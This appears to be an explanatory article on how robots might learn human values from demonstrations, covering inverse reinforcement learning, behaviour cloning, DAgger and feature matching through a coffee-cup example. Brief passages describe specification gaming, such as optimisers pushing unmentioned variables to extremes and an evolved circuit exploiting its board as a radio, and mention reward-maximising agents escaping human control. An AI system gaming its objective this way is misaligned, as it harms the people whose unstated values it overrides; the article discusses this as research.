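# How robots could learn human values by watching people, and why it is hard in homes, classrooms, operating rooms and cockpits

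## What it means for a robot to learn values by watching

A robot that learns values by watching works out what people care about from what they do, then uses what it has learned to choose its own actions. The usual alternative is for an engineer to write the robot's objective by hand. Researchers have worked on the idea since the late 1990s, mostly under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and have tried it on robot arms and vehicles and in simulated worlds. It is most attractive where a robot works close to people and nobody can list in advance everything its work might damage.

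### The coffee cup

A robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop, to a woman sitting at the other end. She said only "bring me my coffee", but she also cares that the coffee stays in the cup and off the laptop, that the hot cup keeps away from her face, that the arm doesn't swing towards her while she is reading, and that the coffee is still warm when it arrives. She would find it odd if someone asked her to mention all this.

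Roboticists often use versions of this scene. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a "laptop task", in which an arm must hold a cup upright and never pass it above electronics. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) begins with a coffee cup, a cluttered table and a laptop.

Suppose an engineer writes rules for a robot arm handing someone a cup: keep the cup upright, stay thirty centimetres from the laptop and fifty from any person, and finish within fifteen seconds. Even sensible rules like these fail almost at once. The fifty-centimetre rule forbids the handover. If the desk is narrow, no path satisfies all the rules, and the engineer hasn't specified which one to relax. The rules also don't cover phones, passports or cats. An arm that carries the cup a metre above the keyboard obeys the laptop rule, though a slip from that height would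 be worse than a slip beside the laptop. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper by Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, opens with almost exactly this failure: a person sees an arm carrying a mug too high over a table and pushes it down.

Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that adding more rules to patch the objective doesn't work, because the system still searches for the highest score and will take the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. In the cup example, the objective didn't mention the cup's height. Soares quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who observed that when an objective mentions only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

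Soares was writing about superintelligent machines, and a desktop arm searches through far fewer plans than such a machine would. But one of his examples involves only a simple genetic algorithm, which Bird and Layzell used in 2002 to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

Rules also work less well when the context changes. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of tests for robots that adapt to personal preferences, includes a task in which a robot must put a mug on a plate. The robot is told that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch. It passes only if it grasps the mug by the handle, which isn't mentioned in the prompt.

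### Values, preferences, norms, goals and skills

A *value* is something a person treats as worth having or protecting, and it guides their choices across many situations. The woman at the desk values her work, so she keeps coffee away from the laptop, backs up her files and locks her office. A *preference* is narrower and ranks particular options, such as a path behind the laptop over a path across it. A *norm* is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, such as not reaching across someone's face. The *goal* is the outcome to bring about, here a cup within her reach. A *skill* is the ability to perform an action reliably, such as moving a full cup without spilling.

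Psychologists disagree about what values are, and engineers tend to settle for a workable definition. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of values as "abstract concepts that guide behaviour" whose interpretation depends on context. The abstraction matters because a robot that has learned only a preference about one laptop has learned nothing about the tablet that replaces it. *GIFT* (2026) describes an attempt to generalize from specific cases using a language model, which receives examples of a person's preferred robot movements and must state the motive behind them. The model is instructed to write about sharp objects near fruit instead of scalpels near peaches.

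The difference between learning a skill and learning the value behind it is clearest in expert work. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a surgeon joining two ends of bowel, and precisely reproduces the spacing, depth and tension of the stitches. The next patient's tissue is swollen and fragile, and the same tension tears it. The surgeon would have tied those stitches more loosely, or stopped, because the goal was for the bowel to heal.

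Or suppose a tutoring robot copies a good teacher, who asks a question, waits eight seconds and then offers a hint. The robot reproduces the pause and the wording exactly, but it gives the hint to a pupil who is halfway to the answer, and so interrupts the thinking that the teacher's pause was meant to allow.

Copying a person's actions and inferring the reasons behind them are different methods, but both start from an interpretation of the person. In *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, Cederborg (2017) points out that copying assumes a person's actions show what they would like the learner to do. Someone eating candy in front of the television, for example, may not want the learner to do the same. Assuming that the person is pursuing some goal slightly clumsily doesn't solve the problem, because a capable learner could then treat tooth damage as the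 goal and find a more efficient way to cause it.

### States, features and weights

The formal vocabulary is small. A *state*, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as where the arm, the cup, the laptop and the person are. An *action*, a, is something the robot can do next. A *policy*, π, is a rule for what the robot does in each state. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person doing the task, and its path through the states is a *trajectory*. A *feature*, φ, is a measurable aspect of a situation, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. A *reward function*, R, gives each situation or action a number for how good it is, and is the usual mathematical stand-in for values.

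In the simplest common version, the reward is a weighted sum of k features:

R(s) = θ · φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Each weight θ sets how much its feature raises or lowers the reward. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states.

Suppose the robot scores each path for the cup on two features: the seconds the trip takes, weighted −1, and the seconds the cup spends over the laptop, weighted −10. The straight path takes six seconds, one of them over the laptop, and scores −6 − 10 = −16. A detour that avoids the laptop takes nine seconds and scores −9, so the robot takes the detour. If the laptop weight were −2, the straight path would score −8 and the robot would take that instead. The two paths tie when the weight is −3. In this small model, learning what the woman values means estimating her laptop weight from her behaviour. If she carries the cup herself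 and takes the detour, and if she chose the path that scores better under her own weights, then her laptop weight is −3 or lower, but one trip can't show how much lower.

The arithmetic is easy once somebody has chosen the features. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the right ones are given. The Washington slides list about 95 for a single cup, including histograms of its distance to objects. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use five for a mug-delivery task: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, plus the angle of the mug. Each can be something to seek, something to avoid or irrelevant, so even five features allow 3⁵ − 1 = 242 different preferences, excluding the case where nothing matters. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) consider it impossible to write a complete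 list of relevant features in advance for most real tasks.

Even when a feature is on the robot's list, the robot may not learn that it matters to people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports trials with a real robot carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat and a stove. When the demonstrations hadn't conveyed that the cat mattered, the robot followed up with a standard method of asking people to compare trajectories. Its top-ranked trajectories still took the knife substantially closer to the cat.

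Weights also leave things out, even when they are correct. A weight of −10 on the laptop is the same whether the woman worries about the price of the machine or about an unsaved thesis, yet the two worries call for different behaviour once she has saved the file. A weighted sum trades off everything it contains, so enough saved seconds will always outweigh some risk of a scald. A larger weight on scalding only increases the number of seconds needed. An empty cup can pass over the laptop harmlessly, but separate weights on "how full" and "time over laptop" cannot express that, so an engineer has to add a feature for liquid above electronics.

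*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a more general version of this criticism. It argues that people care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine will have to infer some values from others, and that simple utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) hide the structure it would need to do so. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recover some of this structure by giving each value its own reward component. A person's *value system* is then the set of weights on those components, and an engineer can at least see which value was outweighed in a decision. But the components are still added in a weighted sum, so the weights set how much of one value makes up for the loss of another.

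Bobu and colleagues note that people are notoriously unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences, so asking them to supply the weights directly does not help much. This is a major reason for robots to learn by watching people instead.

### Where the idea came from

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the question in three pages: given the way someone behaves, what reward would explain it? Two years later came the first algorithms, from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and they ran straight into the difficulty that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. (A reward of zero everywhere fits all of it.)

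*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two motives in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, both modest: modelling how humans and animals learn, and building an agent that performs well in a particular domain. Ng and Russell knew a machine could imitate a policy directly, but thought the reward function often described the behaviour far more compactly.

A second line of work began with a much bigger worry, that machines might improve themselves beyond human control. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal would often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed instead "value learners", which start with many candidate utility functions, each with a probability, and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the scheme with a drone that can take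 a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The drone would rate each flight by its average value across the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Dewey's proposal requires designers to first specify what counts as evidence about the utility function, which is most of the problem for a robot that learns by watching.

Soares's January 2015 report, which named the value learning problem, pointed out that a machine may be clever enough to work out what people intended and still not act on it. Its designers have to build it both to understand those intentions and to pursue them.

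Russell brought the two lines together in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compares these principles to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, though Asimov's laws prescribe conduct and Russell's principles concern where a machine's objective comes from. The uncertainty matters most because it gives the machine a reason to keep watching people. If its objective were fixed, it would gain nothing from further evidence about what they want. Russell and his colleagues formalise this idea as the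 assistance game.

### Whether "preference" is enough

Russell states his principles in terms of preferences. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had already argued that the standard concept of preference leaves out too much to define human values. Economics and decision theory treat a preference as a black box, describing the options and the choice a person makes but not how the person arrives at it.

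Sotala describes a test in which a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knows that she will get the tray she *doesn't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five. Anyone inferring their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Adults have similar conflicts, like an addict who wants a drug but wishes not to want it. Wanting and liking also rely on separate processes in the brain, so a person can want something that gives no pleasure.

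A black box also gives no guidance on new cases. American law once held that landowners controlled the space above their land with no upper limit. After aircraft arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Someone who knew only the old preference would have had to ban flights over private land, but someone who knew why people want to control their land could see that a plane far overhead takes little of that control away.

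Sotala suggests that values are concepts, rather than preferences, that capture what a person's previously rewarding situations have in common. On this account, the person comes to value those situations for their own sake through these concepts. The brain would store this value at least partly as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to the concept, and that feeling would change with circumstances.

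Sotala's criticism is more convincing than his replacement definition, which he calls preliminary. A definition centred on liking has trouble with the nurse who checks on a patient at four in the morning and enjoys no part of it. It also bases values on feelings that a camera can't record. Russell names preferences that change over time as an open problem and cites work on people who don't know their own preferences. The two disagree mainly about how much of a person the concept of preference can describe, and less about whether machines should learn from people.

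### Why surgeons, teachers and pilots are hard to learn from

The coffee cup is an easy case because it has one owner, the trip takes seconds, and a spill is obvious. Expert work has none of these advantages, and it also raises the moral question of whether a machine should copy the experts' faults along with their judgement.

The decisions that reveal most about an expert's values are often rare. An airline pilot can go a whole career without a real engine failure on take-off. Recordings of ordinary flights show smooth handling but almost nothing about what the pilot would protect first if it were impossible to protect everything, and another thousand hours of uneventful flying would not fill this gap. Merker and colleagues describe the same gap on a tabletop, where some features stay constant or rarely come up, so the person never gets a chance to show how the robot should treat them.

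A demonstration doesn't come labelled as good or bad, and its results can also appear long after the recording stops. A surgical join may leak days after the operation. If a teacher lets a pupil struggle with fractions in October, the benefit may not show until the following spring, after dozens of other lessons have also affected the pupil's progress.

The robot also has to work out whom the expert was acting for. In Russell's example of medical treatment, the relevant preferences belong to patients, relatives, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers. A surgeon who speeds up near the end of an operation may be shortening the patient's time under anaesthetic or making room for the next patient. The hand movements look the same either way, so a robot that fits one set of weights to them will blend the two motives.

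Much expert judgement consists of deciding not to do something. If a pilot considers diverting around a storm, weighs the fuel and the passengers' connections, and stays on course, the flight path is the same as if the pilot had never thought about it. A teacher who stays silent may be tactful or distracted. Merker and colleagues find this ambiguity even in the coffee cup example. If a person carries the cup past the laptop at a different distance every time, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been busy keeping the cup level.

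## Choosing what the robot watches and what it records

Before a robot can learn anything from the woman with the coffee, someone has to decide how to record her. She could steer the robot's arm from a distance, push it through the motion by hand, carry the cup in a gripper fitted with sensors, or wear a camera. The robot could also arrive after she has left and look at how she keeps her desk. Researchers mostly compare these sources by how well a robot performs the task after learning from them. But a recording can be good enough to teach the task and still leave out most of the evidence about what she values.

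### Steering the robot from a distance

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. The recording contains the robot's camera footage and the commands it received, so the robot can execute the same actions without translation. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks this kind of data as the most directly usable and the most expensive, because every hour requires a robot, an operator and a reset of the scene.

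The operator never touches the cup. *Tacinf* (2026) notes that without force feedback, operators have to judge contact mainly by eye. A tight grip in the recording may therefore only mean that the operator couldn't feel how tight it was.

The controller also shapes the behaviour. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) describes the recorded actions as the person's own policy distorted by the device. Joysticks, for example, make straight lines easy, so a straight path past the laptop might reflect the joystick more than indifference to the laptop. Some systems guess what the operator is reaching for and help the arm get there, and Ye and colleagues recommend reporting how much help the operator had.

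They also describe a collection of 12,000 demonstrations that includes where the operator was looking on the robot's camera display. Its makers use gaze to train the robot's visual attention, but gaze could also help the robot learn values. An operator who keeps glancing at the laptop is probably thinking about it, even if the arm's path doesn't show this.

### Moving the arm by hand

In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm by hand while the motors only cancel out the arm's weight. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach three tasks this way, and also with a joystick and with hand gestures. Wrapping a cable took 24 seconds with hand-guiding and over a minute with either of the other methods. When the robot replayed the recordings, it succeeded 58% of the time with hand-guiding, 53% with the joystick and 49% with gestures.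 The joystick did better than hand-guiding at picking up a peg, with 99% success against 88%. Every participant found hand-guiding the easiest.

Guiding the arm by hand is also tiring, and each demonstration has to be done twice, because the motors weren't driving the arm the first time and the robot must replay the motion to work out which commands would produce it. The recorded positions also leave out force. Li and colleagues found that hand-guided data produced the best robots for opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but it fell short for pressing a sanitizer pump, where reaching the recorded position wasn't enough. The missing force matters even more when the robot is learning values, since a carer lifting a patient's arm gently and one lifting it roughly can follow the same path.

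Most of the twelve participants preferred to control the arm by hand-guiding, but said they would use teleoperation to collect data on a large scale. Combining the two methods on the drawer and glass tasks gave success rates 20% higher on average than either alone.

### Instrumented tools

A handheld gripper with a camera and position tracking lets people record demonstrations without a robot present. The best known, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), costs much less than teleoperation and needs less skill. *HumanoidUMI* (2026) reports a trial in which a novice had ten minutes of instruction and another ten minutes to record coffee deliveries on foot. The novice produced 61 valid demonstrations with the handheld system and one by teleoperation.

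The camera usually sits at the wrist. According to *HoMMI* (2026), this fundamentally limits how much of the wider task it can see. It may film the cup clearly but never show the laptop or the woman's face. A robot could learn to carry a cup from this footage, but it would have little chance of learning what she was protecting.

Gloves with sensors record the fingers directly. *EasyMimic* (2026) notes that they are hard to calibrate and that their readings drift. Their soft sensors also respond when the hand bends, so they can miss the light contact that a careful touch often consists of. Similar sensors can go on a surgeon's instruments.

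### Ordinary video and the correspondence problem

Video of people is by far the easiest source to collect in quantity, and people move more naturally with bare hands than when holding a gripper. But video contains no robot commands, and Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) that images alone can't fully determine the forces involved.

Much of the footage is also unusable. In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that others had already filtered for hands handling objects. Only 83, or 4%, passed their quality checks.

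A robot that learns from video also faces the *correspondence problem*. Its body differs from a person's, so it needs a rule for which of its actions count as the same as the person's. For example, a human hand has five soft fingers, while many grippers have two hard ones. Converting one body's motion into another's is called retargeting. The handheld tools reduce the problem, but a person can still swing a gripper into positions the robot's arm can't reach. *RUMI* (2026) addresses this by projecting an outline of the robot into the user's headset, so the user notices impossible poses while recording.

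*Do as I Do* turns ordinary video of a person handling an object into movements for a robot hand. It first tracks the person's hand and builds a three-dimensional model of the object from the footage, then searches in a physics simulator for robot hand movements that would move the object the same way. Matching finger positions alone often fails because a small error in the reconstruction leaves the fingers inside the object or slipping off it. To address this, the system holds the object still at the start while the simulated hand finds a grip, and adds random pushes so that unstable grips fail. It succeeded on 71% of the reconstructed clips in simulation, compared with 25% for the earlier method it builds on. The team also ran ten of the resulting motions on real robot hands.

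The system keeps the motion of a hand and one object but not their surroundings. Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge that people's intentions also show in how their hands relate to the scene. Given a video of the woman carrying her cup around the laptop, the system could reproduce the detour without any record of what she was avoiding.

A robot can translate a person's motion perfectly to its own body and still get the reason for it wrong. A person holds a hot mug by its handle to protect her fingers. A metal gripper doesn't need that protection. If it copied her grip when handing her the mug, she would have to take the hot side, so it should leave the handle free.

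### Motion, progress or values?

A group led from ETH Zürich trained three models on about a million samples of human video (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Failure*). The first proposes actions, the second predicts how each action would change the scene, and the third, which the group calls a value model, scores how close the scene is to success. To make people and robots comparable, the group represented each hand by the position and angle of its wrist and one number for how closed the hand is.

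They then adapted the last two models using about 400 episodes that a robot had collected on its own in three hours. For each task, the robot also got 25 teleoperated demonstrations and two rounds of 20 practice attempts. When an attempt failed, the system found a similar moment in a successful attempt, generated several alternative actions, predicted their results and kept the highest-scoring action as a training example. People reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure, but made no corrections. The average success rate across seven tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer, rose from 40% to 81%.

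The scoring clearly helped. On the five tasks where the team tested this, picking randomly among the same alternatives gave 52% success, against 85% for the full method. But the score has little to do with values in the sense used here. Its basic training target at time t is

V(t) = γ^(T−t) · r

where T is when the episode ends, r is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a scene ten steps from success scores 0.90 and one a hundred steps away scores 0.37. Two successful episodes of equal length get identical targets even if the robot knocked over a glass in one of them, unless the person marking it counted that as a failure.

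The model also sometimes missed irreversible changes. In eight failed episodes with such changes, 18% of the frames after the error still passed every check and were used for training as if they were useful corrections.

*Do as I Do* learns motion, and the ETH system learns motion, consequences and a measure of progress. *HOST* (2026), which teaches a robot a skill from a single human video, also relies on progress, using one scale to measure how far the person and the robot are through the task. *KnowDemo* (2026) gets somewhat closer to values by separating what a task requires from what may vary. But the requirement that the cup stay upright doesn't include the reason for it, or what the robot should give up to meet it. In the ETH study, the only direct evidence of what anyone cared about was the mark for success or failure.

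### What people leave behind in a room

A robot can learn some of what people want without seeing them do anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) is based on the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot can infer that Alice was probably avoiding the vase, because she has been walking around the room and it is still intact.

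An intact vase is stronger evidence that a person cares about it if that person has crossed the room many times. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on one crossing in twenty, and a person who does care breaks it on one in ten thousand. After one crossing, the vase is likely to be intact either way. After a hundred, the chance that it is still intact is 0.6% with the careless person and 99% with the careful one, so finding it intact favours the careful person by about 167 to 1.

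Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole histories. For a set of reward weights θ, the probability of the room's present state s₀ is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum covers every past sequence of events τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, assuming that Alice chose better actions more often than worse ones. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one it was explicitly given.

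"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" reports tests of this in small simulated grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and it inferred from apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. In another room it put a fresh battery in a toy train, which methods that penalise any change to the room failed to do when the instructions didn't mention the train. But when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot broke it, because the vase being intact was no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it. The robot did avoid this vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then passed it.

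The method spares people the considerable work of giving demonstrations, but the robot must know how the room works and how long people have been there. If it assumes Alice has had a hundred time steps to pick two apples, it infers that she doesn't much want apples. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated walking and balancing bodies, but cautioned that Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) takes a more modest approach, combining the room's current arrangement with earlier observations of the user putting things away.

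### The features a robot can use

The robot can learn from all this evidence only what its features capture. If two paths have the same feature values, a weighted sum of those features gives them the same reward whatever the weights are, so more demonstrations won't help the robot learn to prefer one over the other.

In the coffee example, the path straight over the laptop takes six seconds and the path around it takes nine. If time is the robot's only feature, it can't attribute the woman's choice of the longer path to the laptop. It must either treat her choice as a mistake or give time a positive weight and conclude that she prefers slow deliveries. If she takes the detour every day, the second explanation looks increasingly likely.

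Engineers can write features by hand, as Shah and colleagues did with the number of broken vases. Anyone can inspect the list of features, but they will notice that the laptop is missing only if they think to look for it.

A robot can also learn its features instead of relying on a hand-written list. Lindner and colleagues trained a network to compress each state into a few numbers from which it could reconstruct the state, and used those numbers as features. They couldn't learn the features from the observed state alone, because a reward of 1 for exactly that state and 0 for every other would fit it perfectly. But compression keeps what helps to reconstruct a scene, so it may preserve a large table better than a small cable that someone could trip over. The resulting numbers are also hard for a person to check.

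A third option is to use a language model, because its training text covers much of what people worry about. Merker and colleagues use one to pick out the features on a candidate list that are likely to matter for a task. Narrowing the list also saves computation, because their method compares subsets of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and each extra feature doubles the number. The model is likely to list the coffee's distance from electronics, but less likely to list its distance from the handwritten letter that a particular user cares about most. Someone also has to turn the phrase "near the laptop" into a measurement that the robot's cameras can make. Asking the model for a long list and letting the user add to it seems safer than relying on either alone.

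### A checklist for the dataset

A dataset meant for inferring values should contain:

- The surroundings as well as the hands, including people, pets and fragile things that nobody touched.
- The other options the person had. A detour means little if a chair blocked the short path.
- Situations in which values conflict, such as a full cup and a hurry.
- Mistakes and recoveries. Ye and colleagues list these among the data that are still scarce. A person who grabs the laptop before the falling cup has shown which one matters more.
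- Occasions when the person declined to act, with a note that they could have acted. Routine cleaning can delete these: Paliwal and colleagues dropped 29 clips because nothing happened in them or the action ran across a cut.
- The outcome, including any harm that appeared later, and who judged it.
- The recording device, any automatic assistance, and whom the person was working for.

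## Copying actions or inferring the reasons for them

A robot can learn in two ways from a few hundred recordings of people carrying cups across cluttered desks. With *behaviour cloning*, it learns a policy that reproduces what people did in each situation. With *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), it looks for a reward function that would explain their choices, then plans its own movements to score well on it. On a desk much like the recorded ones, robots trained in these two ways may move almost identically. They start to differ when a laptop is somewhere new, the desk is longer, or the arm has drifted to a place where nobody in the recordings held a cup.

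### Cloning a driver

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of courses at Stanford University, break it into four steps. An engineer collects demonstrations, which amount to pairs of a state s and the action a that the person took there. The engineer then picks a type of model for the policy π, such as a neural network, and a loss, which measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. Finally, a computer adjusts the model until the total loss is as small as possible. If the loss is the squared error, the computer minimises

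Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

over all recorded pairs i. No reward appears anywhere in this procedure.

An early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau explained in *ALVINN* that the first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from a driver, because real pictures covering enough different conditions would have been hard to collect.

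By 1990 the van could learn from a human driver, as Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. While a person drove at about four miles an hour, the network received the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and adjusted itself to predict the driver's steering. After about five minutes, this network of only about 5,000 connections could steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

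A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never saw how to get back there from the edge. To fix this, Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate each camera image, making 14 extra images in which the van seemed to be up to 1.25 metres off course or turned by up to six degrees. For each one, a simple steering model calculated how to bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. This works on a road because geometry gives the right correction, but there is no comparable formula for a cup that has started to tip next to someone's face.

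ALVINN also showed that a clone can pick up the wrong cue. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to steer mostly by the ditch. When the van drove back with the ditch on its left, the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. Similarly, if a stapler sat beside the laptop in every recording, a cup-carrying robot might learn to swing wide of staplers.

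The 1988 network also had difficulty at forks in the road, where it sometimes favoured two very different directions at once and the steering swung between them. With a squared-error loss, the result can be worse. If half the people pass 30 centimetres to the left of the laptop and half 30 centimetres to the right, the prediction with the smallest total error is the average, which goes straight over the laptop. Many newer policies avoid this by predicting a probability for each possible action instead of one best guess.

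### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next, whereas a program that labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next. If the cup drifts two centimetres towards the laptop, the next camera image looks slightly less like the recordings, so the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong, and the cup drifts further. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations the robot meets and those in its training data. Here the robot's own actions cause the difference.

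Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, the task takes T steps, and each step costs at most 1. The policy's expected total cost J(π) then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π*) is the expert's cost. The square has a simple explanation. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

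A robot arm that makes ten decisions a second makes 60 on a six-second trip. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it would average 0.06 mistakes per trip if mistakes didn't affect later decisions. The formula allows up to 3.6 extra mistakes. Doubling the length of the trip doubles the first figure to 0.12 and quadruples the second to 14.4. For an hour of work, the formula guarantees nothing, because it allows more mistakes than the arm makes decisions.

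This is a worst case, and an arm in open space may drift back on course by luck. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that for some tasks the total error does grow with the square of the task's length. A better guarantee therefore needs either further assumptions about the task or a different way of collecting data.

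### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues collected the data differently. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with an ordinary clone. The clone performs the task and records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones. The expert then labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The policy trains again on the old and new pairs together, and the cycle repeats. The expert can also take over some of the control in early rounds, since a poor first policy may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

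One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off the edge. A person supplied the correct steering. Training on more of the person's own laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and had stopped falling after fifteen.

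In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of standing next to one. DAgger collected such examples because Mario got stuck during practice.

The policies in these games were very simple by today's standards, but the guarantee behind the method doesn't depend on their size. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

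u · T · ε

where ε is now the error rate that the best available policy can reach in the situations the robot itself gets into. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When nobody could recover, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning. A person can steer a drifting cup back on course, but can't get coffee out of a keyboard.

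DAgger is also demanding for the expert, who has to say what they would have done at a moment they never experienced, perhaps with the cup already tilting. Outside a simulator, the robot has to make its mistakes in the real world, near people. Gammelli and colleagues describe an alternative in which the robot estimates its confidence in each action and requests a demonstration when that confidence drops below a threshold. This avoids some of the accidents, provided that the robot's confidence is low when it is about to make a mistake. Chen and colleagues' system at ETH Zürich generates the corrections itself, so an expert doesn't have to supply them.

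### Guessing the weights and checking them

IRL starts with a guess at the reward weights θ. The computer works out how a robot with those weights would behave, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. It repeats these steps until the planned paths resemble the recorded ones. For example, the first guess might give zero weight to time spent over the laptop. The best path under that guess goes straight across the keyboard, but the people in the recordings went round it, so the computer makes the laptop weight negative and plans again.

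The computer must solve a planning problem on each turn of the loop, so it needs a model of what every action would do. It also needs a rule for choosing between reward functions, since several can fit the same behaviour. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell's original approach was to consider only rewards that made the expert's behaviour optimal, then pick the one that did best on additional criteria.

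### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way for the robot to perform as well as the expert without identifying the right weights. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ(s), and calculated how much of each feature a policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Here E means the average over many runs, and γ, again slightly below 1, makes later moments count for less. The expected reward of a policy is θ · μ(π). If the robot accumulates the same amounts as the person, such as time over the laptop and travel time, it gets the same reward whatever the weights are. If the amounts are close, the rewards are also close, as long as the weights are bounded.

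The algorithm begins with a list containing one random policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the person outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the person more than a tiny margin. A human can then choose a policy from the list, or the robot can mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each run, so that its averages match the person's.

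Matching averages can miss something a person would care about. If the feature is distance to the laptop, a robot could match someone who always passes at 30 centimetres by alternating between 10 and 50. Both get the same score from a weighted sum, but the laptop's owner might not consider them equally good.

Abbeel and Ng compared their method with direct copying in a simulated grid of 16,384 squares, where a few of 64 larger regions carried rewards and 30% of moves went wrong. With only a few demonstrations, the IRL agent performed nearly as well as the expert. The copying methods needed far more demonstrations, and some never came as close. One of them repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random everywhere else. IRL had an advantage in this comparison, though, because its agent was given the right features and an exact model of the grid.

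They also drove a simulated car along a highway in five styles, for two minutes each, and let the algorithm imitate them. These are some of the weights behind the learned behaviour:

| Driving style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane, then the middle, then the left | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
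| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.108 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
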